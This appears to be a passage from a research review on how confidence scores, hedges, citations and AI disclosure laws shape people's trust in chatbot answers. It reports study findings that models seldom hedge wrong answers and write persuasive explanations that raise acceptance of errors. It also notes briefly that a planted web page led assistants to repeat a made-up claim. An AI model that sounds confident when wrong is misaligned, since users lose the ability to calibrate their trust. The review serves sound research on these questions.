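Chen and colleagues expected the range to lower trust by showing the possible error, but initial trust was higher with the range (4.18 out of 5) than without it (3.34). With the cautious wording, it was 3.37, about the same as without the range. By the end of the trial, after seven days of use, trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

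Daily totals and cautious wording made drivers more likely to keep using the tool but did not raise trust. However, Chen and colleagues counted drivers who missed the next day's survey as no longer relying on the tool, and only 33 of the 51 completed the trial. With so few people, the groups may also have differed by chance. The researchers did not compare how drivers responded to good and bad estimates under each format, so the trial cannot show which format calibrated their reliance.

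Drivers also trusted the tool more, and were more likely to keep using it, when they felt they had earned at least as much as it predicted that day. This is a rough way to judge an estimate, because even a perfect average will be too high on some days. The range could have helped them allow for this, but three of the four drivers interviewed about it said that, to some extent, they had looked more at the optimistic figure than at the average. One lost trust in the tool largely because its pessimistic figures seemed too low to be true, although a tenth of past earnings had been even lower.

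## Answers that put their uncertainty into words

Few chatbots show a confidence score, so most people judge an answer's reliability from its wording. An answer can express doubt with a hedge, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". Hedges can vary from answer to answer, as scores do, and they appear in the sentence a person is already reading. They help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if they are more common in the wrong ones.

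### What readers infer from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with the confidence that people inferred from the models' text. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. All three models are now several generations old. For the exam questions, internal confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

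In the main experiments, 301 people each read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some saw the model's ordinary explanations. Others saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. The researchers then kept only the ratings for which the wording matched that confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, "not sure" counted as a match when confidence was 65% or lower, and "sure" when it was above 75%.

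The table gives the expected calibration error (lower is better) and the AUROC (higher is better).

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: internal confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error: people, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUROC: internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
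| AUROC: people, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC: people, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people overestimated the accuracy of the models' exam answers and were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the wording of the explanations matched the model's confidence, the gap between people and models in telling right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, shrank by between a third and two thirds.

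The gap in calibration partly reflects the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from all levels of internal confidence, so hard ones were unusually common. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger trivia set right, but only 63% of the questions in the experiment. Someone who expected 85% accuracy would have been well calibrated on the larger set but would have overestimated accuracy in the experiment by 22 points. The gap in AUROC is harder to explain this way, because the model's own probabilities scored much higher on the same questions.

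GPT-3.5's answers came with a long explanation (a median of 115 words), a short one (34 words) or none, only the answer and the statement of confidence. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). A chatbot that explains everything at length may therefore make people more likely to accept its answers, whether they are right or wrong.

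The benefit of matched wording is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests. Nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. The AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 instead of 0.69 when averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, which is still better than 0.59.

Matched wording did not improve people's own answers to the exam questions. Across these experiments, people gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. As in Zhang's experiment with census data, recognising a doubtful answer didn't help people who had no better answer of their own.

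### "I'm not sure, but..."

A hedge is more useful to people who can look things up. For *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had produced in July 2023, of which four were right and four were wrong.

One group saw these answers without hedges. For a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and for a third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong.

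People who saw no hedges got 63.9% of the questions right. Those who saw first-person hedges got 72.8%, a significant improvement, while those who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9%, which was not significantly better than no hedges. People without the AI got 74.2%, so the first-person hedges mostly undid the harm of consulting a system that was wrong half the time.

The next table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI, with d′ calculated from the two rates.

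| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with no hedges | 89% | 67% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92% | 56% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89% | 48% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 95% | 67% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83% | 52% | 0.91 |

Within the first-person group, a hedge made people less likely to accept an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An impersonal hedge lowered acceptance of right answers by 12 points and of wrong answers by 15, and d′, a measure of how well people told the two apart, fell.

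Surprisingly, the first-person group did better than the group with no hedges even on unhedged answers. With d′ unchanged, a stricter threshold would have raised final accuracy by only about one point. The actual gain was nine points, so these people must have been better at choosing which answers to reject.

The most likely reason is that people checked the answers. Those in the first-person group reported doing an internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Occasional hedges may have kept them alert throughout the task, although the groups did not differ significantly in how much they searched overall. The comparison of right and wrong answers was also exploratory, and each person in the groups with hedges saw only about two of each kind.

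Kim and colleagues also asked participants why they thought the system had expressed uncertainty. People who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the AI's limitations (21% vs. 7%), while people who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed hard questions or poor sources (52% vs. 41%). This might explain why only the first-person hedges seem to have helped people reject wrong answers that had no hedge. Someone who blames the system's limitations, rather than a hard question, has reason to doubt its other answers too.

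First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for no hedges and 3.36 for impersonal ones). A company that wants repeat customers might therefore prefer impersonal hedges, even though they are less effective.

In a newer experiment, Poelitz and colleagues put hedges on exactly the turns where the AI was wrong, and acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly (79% and 74%), so d′, a measure of how well people told correct turns from wrong ones, rose from about 0.6 to 1.1. When the hedges instead followed the system's own estimate of its uncertainty, 29 of the 42 hedged turns were wrong, and none of the changes was significant. People accepted the errors that these hedges missed slightly more often than before (62% against 56%), perhaps because they took the lack of a hedge as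 a sign that the AI was right.

### Marking words, steps or the whole answer

A hedge at the start of an answer covers everything after it, even if only one claim is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested coloured words and an argument diagram, both of which marked the doubt more precisely. Neither is a hedge, but anyone writing a hedge also has to decide how much of the answer it should cover.

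The coloured words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and the increase was about the same for right and wrong answers. When only a few words in an answer are dark red, the rest may look reliable. The colours were also a poor guide to truth, because they showed how predictable each word was to the model, and a false sentence can consist entirely of predictable words. Some participants used the colours to decide what to check, while others found them distracting.

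Bo's highlighted words had the opposite effect on agreement, so neither experiment suggests that marking single words reliably helps people find errors.

The diagram, which gave a percentage for each step of the argument, did not change agreement. But people opened a link for 32% of questions, down from 56%, and ran a search for 25%, down from 34%. They also became less sure of their own answers, rating their confidence at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.25 without marks. A score for the whole answer lowered this rating to 4.09, while the coloured words had no significant effect on it. Feeling less certain evidently did not lead people to check other sources, and none of the formats significantly changed how many questions they got right.

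The word colours came from the model's probabilities, while the other two formats used percentages that the model generated when prompted. The quality of the estimates may therefore have differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of where the doubt appears.

### What "very likely" means

People respond strongly to the exact phrase when they have little else to go on. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", and 96% for "I am certain it's". Few speakers would rank "fairly sure" well above "pretty sure", and the difference between their scores may well be chance, since all these percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase.

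Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined decades of psychological research on how people interpret expressions of uncertainty into a list of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings for each. On average, people took "very likely" to mean about 85% and "toss-up" to mean 50%. These averages hide much disagreement. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, note that one reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% confidence and another 70%.

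*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models put probability words in much the same order as people do but rate them as more probable. Suppose a model uses "likely" to mean 80% and a reader takes it to mean 70%. If the answers the model calls "likely" are right 80% of the time, the reader will trust them too little. If the model is overconfident and those answers are right only 70% of the time, the two errors cancel out.

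Duan and colleagues scored hedges by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 using the meanings people give them. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, but worse than chance in the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on school mathematics problems.

A reader could still learn an unusual vocabulary if the model used it consistently, much as Li and Steyvers's participants learned to correct biased scores. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this consistency. They had each model answer the same question repeatedly and treated a statement as more confident if fewer of the other answers contradicted it. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which the model used a given phrase.

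The averages were fairly stable within one kind of task but not across tasks. For GPT-5, a phrase's average was off by 11 points on new questions of the same kind and by 26 points on questions of other kinds. Someone who had learned what its "probably" meant in trivia answers could therefore badly misjudge what the word meant in medical answers.

The phrases also had similar averages, so choosing "perhaps" over "probably" conveyed little. Models kept their phrases in a fairly consistent order across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the correlation between the orders fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. Readers can probably learn more from whether a sentence is hedged than from which hedge it uses.

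### Whether models hedge when they are wrong

The presence of a hedge is a weak signal that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models that had not been told to hedge did so in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers.

These rates imply that about 44 of every 100 answers were wrong. A reader who checked only the hedged answers would check 17, 11 of them wrong, and miss the other 33 errors. If she rejected every hedged answer and accepted the rest, she would accept 89% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5.

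Expressing uncertainty should be easy when a question is vague, because the model has to guess which person or place the user means. The models were wrong on 52% of the vague questions they tried to answer, but they stated their guess or mentioned the missing context before answering in only 5.7% of cases. They hedged wrong answers to vague questions about as often as wrong answers to clear ones.

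Tao and colleagues found large differences between models in how well the confidence expressed in their answers to short factual questions separated correct answers from incorrect ones. They used a small model trained on human ratings to score how confident each answer sounded, and counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence. The AUROC was 0.50 for GPT-5 (no better than chance), 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.76 for GPT-5 mini.

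Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why models' wording conveys so little of their internal confidence. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer detailed, convincing explanations. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it. The user's wording may also matter. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when users may most need a clear statement of uncertainty.

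### Making the wording match

Telling a model to hedge when it is uncertain can help. In Tao and colleagues' tests, this instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82, but GPT-5's only from 0.50 to 0.53. GPT-5's hedges improved substantially when it had more room to reason before answering.

Most users will never give such an instruction, so Tao and colleagues also tried training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to hedge without one. They had it answer each of 200 questions ten times and measured its confidence by how much its answers agreed. They then trained it on answers whose wording matched that confidence. Without the instruction, its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on one set of questions and from 0.48 to 0.58 on a harder one.

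A company can also rewrite a model's answers without changing the model. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, first estimate a confidence level for each answer and correct that estimate using earlier answers known to be right or wrong. They then look up hedges that convey about the corrected level of confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. This improved calibration by up to 58%. However, language models judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded, and the improvement might not carry over to human readers, who may interpret the same hedges differently.

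Better wording cannot convey more information than the model's internal confidence contains. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a model that has well-calibrated confidence and is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold more than half of its correct answers.

Suppose the same model hedged those answers instead. Of every 100 answers, about 39 would have no hedge, and only two of these would be wrong. The other 61 would be hedged, and about 38 of them would be right. A reader who rejected every hedged answer would discard more right answers than wrong ones, so she would do better to check the hedged answers.

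## Citations and links to sources

Many chatbots now put numbered citations or links beside their statements, which give a reader who doubts an answer somewhere to check it. A citation can help her tell right answers from wrong ones if she opens it and finds that the source disagrees with the answer. But she may never open it, and if she takes its presence as a sign that a reliable source supports the answer, she will believe wrong answers more readily as well as right ones.

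### Citations that few people checked

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions they chose themselves. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences at most. Each person saw either no citations, one per answer or five per answer. The citations were bracketed numbers that showed a web address only when someone moved the cursor over them. For about half of the people who saw citations, the addresses came from a web search on the answer. For the rest, the researchers took them at random from other participants' questions, so the cited pages could be unrelated to the answer.

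People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant.

Ding and colleagues conclude that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their figures support this only weakly. They estimate that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, which leaves a rise of about 0.13 for random citations. They did not test that smaller rise by itself, and it could easily be due to chance because ratings typically varied by more than two points.

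Better evidence is that people checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any. Without checking, they couldn't tell a random citation from a relevant one, so most of the added trust must have come from the bracketed numbers themselves. The few answers with random citations that people did check still averaged 7.55, which is too high for checking to explain much of the gap between random and relevant citations. Differences between the groups of people probably explain some of that gap.

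Participants had less trust in answers whose citations they had checked. The researchers had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them. But participants chose what to check, and people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it, so the result doesn't show that checking lowered trust. People who checked a random citation did not trust the next few answers significantly less, so one irrelevant link seems to have had little lasting effect on trust in the chatbot.

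*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour among 20 people who used the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's web browser. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy, but participants felt no need to check them.

### Sources compared with explanations

An experiment can show whether citations also help people reject errors only if it includes wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered every question, and its answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Each person saw one right and one wrong answer in each format.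 People could open the links, which led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, but were asked not to search the web.

The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI, with d′ calculated from the two rates.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −0.33 |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 |
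| With both | 80% | 77% | 0.10 |

In the first two rows, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answer tended to seem more plausible.

Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, as if they had lowered their threshold for accepting any answer. Sources made people accept fewer wrong answers and, if anything, more right ones. The increase for right answers was not significant, but it differed significantly from the effect on wrong answers (p = .002). A disclosure that calibrates trust should produce this pattern, although even with sources people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

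Sources helped some people catch the AI's errors, but they also made people more confident in their final answers. Confidence rose from 4.55 to 5.50 out of 7 when the AI was right. It also rose when the AI was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43, although 68% of those final answers were wrong too.

The best format depends on how accurate the AI is. If the rates in the table held for other systems, people would get the most answers right with sources alone when the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate AI, adding the explanation would help them get more right. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would get about 69 of 100 answers right with sources alone and 74 with both, compared with 90 if they accepted every answer.

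Explanations did expose some errors. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, the AI answered yes and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts only half the continent's people in Brazil. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. Kim and colleagues had not planted the contradictions, so the three answers they appeared with may have been easier to reject for other reasons. If the contradictions did help, readers will lose a useful clue if a model learns to write more coherent explanations but makes no fewer mistakes.

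### What checking costs

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. When people opened a source, they accepted 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones. When they didn't, they accepted 75% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones, no better than chance at telling them apart. Participants again chose whether to open sources, and those who did may be more careful in other ways. Even they accepted most of the wrong answers, so people can evidently reach an accurate page without finding the sentence that settles the question.

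People who opened a source spent 2.11 minutes on a question, compared with 1.08 for those who didn't. Suppose that opening sources caused the whole improvement in accuracy, and that the AI is right 90 times in 100. Someone who opened a source for all 100 questions would spend about 103 extra minutes and gain seven or eight right answers, or about 14 minutes per additional right answer. That time is well worth spending to check a drug dose, but not trivia. Readers who ignore most links may be using their time sensibly, but the links then protect them only if they notice when an answer matters.

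One way to make sources easier to check is to put the evidence on the same screen. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw a verdict of true or false and the AI's stated certainty, and could click to reveal two documents the verdict was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

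This time 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, a d′ of about 1. They also used it more when the AI's certainty was above 50% (63%) than when it was below (47%). The researchers had balanced high and low certainty across right and wrong verdicts, so certainty couldn't help people find the errors. Correctness changed how often people used the verdict by 38 points, and certainty by 16. In Warren and colleagues' experiment with 5,151 people, which also tested source icons, correctness and confidence marks affected ratings about equally. Correctness may have mattered more here because people could read the evidence, but the tasks also differed in many other ways.

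Neither type of explanation changed how often people used the verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. But explanations seemed to replace some reading, since 83% of people without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

The fact-checking experiment can't show how much the evidence helped, because every participant could read it. Some of the wrong verdicts may have looked wrong even without it. The researchers had also removed the sources' names, so participants could not defer to a famous newspaper or a government agency. People apparently still looked for signs of authority. Several tried to guess where the documents came from, and some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

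### Linking a claim to the analysis behind it

A link to a whole document leaves the reader to find the relevant passage. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much narrower kind of citation for chatbots that analyse data. For the claim that 31.3% of shoppers abandoned their purchases, the citation opens a panel that shows which shoppers the chatbot counted and how it calculated the figure.

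Two experiments each had 90 participants who did some data analysis at work. Participants saw ten statements about an online shop. In each experiment, 30 people saw only the statements, 30 also saw the code and its output, and 30 saw the statements with citations whose panels were already open. All ten statements were correct in the first experiment, and four were wrong in the second. The table shows average ratings on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

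| | No support | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, correct statements | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Second experiment, correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Second experiment, wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

Correct statements seemed more accurate with citations than with no support, but not significantly more accurate than with code. Wrong statements seemed less accurate with citations than with either code or no support.

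When the chatbot's statement was correct, both the code and the panel matched it. Participants could take either as confirmation without following every step, and more than half of those who saw code had little or no programming experience. Ratings with code were close to the top of the scale, so ratings with citations could not have been much higher.

When the chatbot made a wrong statement, people who saw the code had to find the mismatch themselves. For the citation group, the researchers had marked the wrong claim and the conflicting part of the panel in red. One wrong statement was that America had over 2,000 times as many visits as Colombia, when the analysis gave 1,844. Another presented a figure for all ages as the figure for people aged 45 to 70.

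The third column therefore shows the combined effect of a citation and an error warning. Like the "False" label on headlines, the red mark requires someone or something to find the errors first. Law and colleagues suggest that a second AI agent could do this, but the marks in their experiment were perfect. A real checker would miss some errors, which would then appear with apparently sound support, and people might believe them more as a result.

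The code column is better evidence of how well people can check for themselves. With no red marks, people who saw code rated correct statements 2.37 points above wrong ones, while people with no support rated the wrong ones slightly higher. But all these figures measure how accurate people thought the statements were. Participants had no decision to make, and the panels were already open, so reading one took no extra clicks.

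More detail can also make checking harder. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey et al., 2026), 26 NASA researchers edited two AI-written texts about four papers on Mars exploration and could ask a chatbot questions about the papers. For one text, the chatbot gave ordinary citations that opened the source passage. For the other, it broke each answer into separate claims, matched them to claims and evidence in the papers, and listed relevant claims that the answer had left out.

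The detailed version lowered trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but people kept about as much of the AI's text (75% against 73% by one measure). They also found the detailed version harder to use. More than half complained about the time limit of about 20 minutes per text, which a slow system made worse, and one said the limit had made them depend on the AI more. The measure counted how many words people changed, so it could not show whether they had corrected mistakes or rewritten sound sentences. But people's doubts evidently didn't lead to much extra editing when they were short of time.

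*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared full source texts, retrieved passages and AI explanations as aids to checking AI answers. It offers preliminary evidence that people rely on AI less appropriately when the answer is complex.

### Whether the sources deserve the trust

Checking an answer against its source helps only if the source is sound. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) examined the sources of a public service at the University of Iceland that answers questions about the European Union. They tested it before its relaunch, as Iceland prepared for an August 2026 referendum on whether to resume membership talks. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from the service's own archive of vetted articles and once by searching the web.

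Five social science students, chosen for their knowledge of European affairs, reviewed 187 web-search answers and flagged at least one cited source in 65 of them (35%). Answers cited almost six sources on average, so the 110 flagged citations were only about 10% of the total. The reviewers called 87 of the flagged citations untrustworthy and the rest irrelevant. In their comments, they most often objected to partisan outlets and opinion pieces. Most flags were one person's judgement, and an answer can be correct even if it cites a partisan website.

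Problems with the sources were hard to detect from the answers alone. Answers with flagged sources were not significantly less relevant to the question, less fluent in Icelandic or more prone to invented facts, though reviewers were less willing to publish them. Ordinary readers may notice even less. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that people's trust in answers built from retrieved sources did not always match the quality of the answers.

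Restricting the chatbot to approved sources, the obvious remedy, has drawbacks. Reviewers could flag archive sources only for being out of date, and they did so in only 6% of the answers from the archive. But those articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and the archive answers addressed the question less than half the time, compared with 92% for web search. When the archive had nothing suitable, the chatbot usually said so.

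The web-search instructions told the model to prefer reputable sources and listed trusted sites, but this had only a modest effect. In a separate test, the list raised the share of citations to the listed sites from 12% to 21%. Unlisted sites aren't necessarily bad, but the model clearly still made most of the choice itself. Bad actors can exploit this. Einarsson and colleagues cite a journalist who put a made-up claim on a personal web page and found mainstream AI assistants repeating it as fact within a day. A reader who followed the citation would have found a real page that agreed with the answer.

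## What disclosure laws require, set against the evidence

Most AI disclosure laws require a notice that AI was involved, and a few require information about how accurate the system is. The table shows the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | What it produces | Who sees it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Notice that one is dealing with AI | Users of chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents | Since 2 August 2026 |
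| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Machine-readable mark in AI-made content | Software | Since 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Visible label on deepfakes and some published text | Readers and viewers | Since 2 August 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Visible label and a mark in the file's metadata | The public, and platforms' software | Since 1 September 2025 |
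| California's SB 243 | Notice that a companion chatbot is not human | Minors, and adults who might be misled | Since 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Accuracy levels and limitations in the instructions | Organisations that use high-risk systems | From December 2027 for most systems |
| US health-IT certification | 31 facts about each predictive tool | Some hospital and clinic staff | Since January 2025, with repeal due at the turn of the year |

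### Notices that a chatbot is a machine

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must design chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents so that people learn by the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this notice should help people avoid over-reliance and "calibrate their trust" in the content.

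The required notice is poorly suited to calibrating trust. It only has to identify the system as artificial, so a company can comply without mentioning errors. The notice is also the same whether an answer is right or wrong. It could still help someone who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a trained human adviser and rely on it accordingly.

In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" did not detectably change what people thought of the chatbot or of their own behaviour. But the participants probably already knew they were talking to a machine, and the Act exempts providers when this is obvious. The notice may matter more on the telephone, where a synthetic voice can pass for a person.

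The Commission expects one prominent notice to be enough in most cases, but wants reminders in riskier settings such as health, legal and financial advice. This makes some sense because a wrong answer there can do more harm, but the Commission also warns that people may stop noticing repeated banners.

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which offer users something like friendship or romance. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. If they know a user is a minor, they must always disclose this and, by default, repeat the reminder at least every three hours, along with a suggestion to take a break.

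The reminder the law requires is almost the same as the banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested on adults in a single conversation. A teenager who has known for months that her companion is software learns nothing from another reminder, so the notice probably won't change how far she trusts the companion's advice. Its suggestion to take a break might still end a long session. The law also requires operators to have procedures for conversations about suicide, which can protect users who ignore every notice.

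### Labels on published content

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The label is a good clue that the content is unreliable, because the definition covers only material that is poor evidence of what it seems to show. In the experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, a bare label made people believe fake news images less, and the EU's labels might have a similar effect.

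Many fakes will have no label, though. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the Act doesn't cover someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media. Platforms that only host other people's content don't have to label it, and content from before 2 August 2026 needs no label. People will therefore see labelled and unlabelled fakes side by side. In the study by Pawelczyk and colleagues, seeing both together slightly raised belief in the unlabelled images.

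Deployers must also label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the economy. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission says the review must include fact-checking, and that a spell-check or quick approval isn't enough. It also says that any substantive change by AI after the editor has signed off cancels the exemption. A newspaper that publishes an AI summary of its report on a town council's decision must label the summary unless an editor has properly checked it.

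This exception could make the label much more informative than a label on everything AI has touched. Suppose a newsroom publishes 100 AI-written articles. Editors check 80 of them, and 2% of those still contain a serious error. Nobody checks the other 20, and 10% of those contain one. If only the unchecked articles carry a label, the labels cover 2 of the expected 3.6 faulty articles, but only 18 of the 96.4 sound ones. A reader who rejected every labelled article would accept 81% of the sound articles and 44% of the faulty ones, a d′ of about 1. She would do better to check the labelled articles than to reject them, since 90% are sound. If the newsroom labelled all 100, the label could not help her tell sound articles from faulty ones.

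Readers can use the label to judge an article only if they know it means that nobody checked the article, but Altay and Gilardi's participants took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had written the whole article. Newsrooms that go beyond the law and disclose AI use in checked articles too, as Trusting News advises, will also make the label a weaker sign that an article is unchecked. Because a label lowers trust, the law's exception for checked articles gives editors a reason to check articles properly, but also a reason to exaggerate how well they checked them.

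China's measures have no general exception for text that an editor has reviewed. Services that generate content must add visible labels in many cases and put a mark in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for these marks and tell users whether a post is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be AI-generated. These three labels indicate how sure the platform is about a post's origin, which may have little to do with whether the post is true.

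Lin and Zhang tested a similar notice on Chinese readers before the measures took effect, and it made false posts more credible and correct ones less so. Their experiment was too small to predict the effect of a national rule. But even if Chinese readers respond as Altay and Gilardi's participants did, the labels won't help them tell true posts from false ones.

### The EU's code and icons

The EU published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026 to help companies comply with the duties to mark and label content. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes an optional icon in three variants. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* reports that one is for fully AI-generated content, another is for partly modified content,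 and the third is a basic marker that deployers can add text to.

Disclosures that distinguish full from partial AI use could correct the assumption that AI did everything. They would help people spot errors only if fully generated content were less accurate than partly generated content, which is plausible for news photographs but less certain for text.

A March 2026 draft of the code (European Commission, 2026) also encouraged an interactive label with a second layer saying what AI had changed, and cited "promising effects on trustworthiness". The Trusting News experiments give some support for adding detail, but many readers missed labels that appeared only when they moved the cursor over an icon.

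It is uncertain how well any of this evidence applies across Europe. In *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026) point out that the disclosure experiments they reviewed used American, Dutch and British participants. An exception is the study of images by Pawelczyk and colleagues, which used German participants.

### Aims that do not depend on calibration

Judging these laws only by whether they calibrate trust would be unfair. The European Commission says Article 50 is also meant to reduce impersonation, fraud and manipulation, and to protect personal autonomy. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that Europeans have "a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read.

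Someone who confides in a stranger online and later discovers that the stranger was a chatbot may feel wronged, even if all its advice was good. A notice at the start would have prevented this. A notice serves this purpose if people see and understand it, even if it doesn't change how much anyone trusts the chatbot's answers.

Another aim is to trace content. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-made text, images, audio and video so that software can detect their origin. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). China's metadata marks include the name or code of the service that produced the content, which could let an investigator trace a fake video to its source.

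Readers never see these marks, so the experiments on trust have little bearing on them. Their usefulness depends on whether they survive, whether they are hard to forge and whether platforms act on them. The research on content credentials gives reason to doubt all three.

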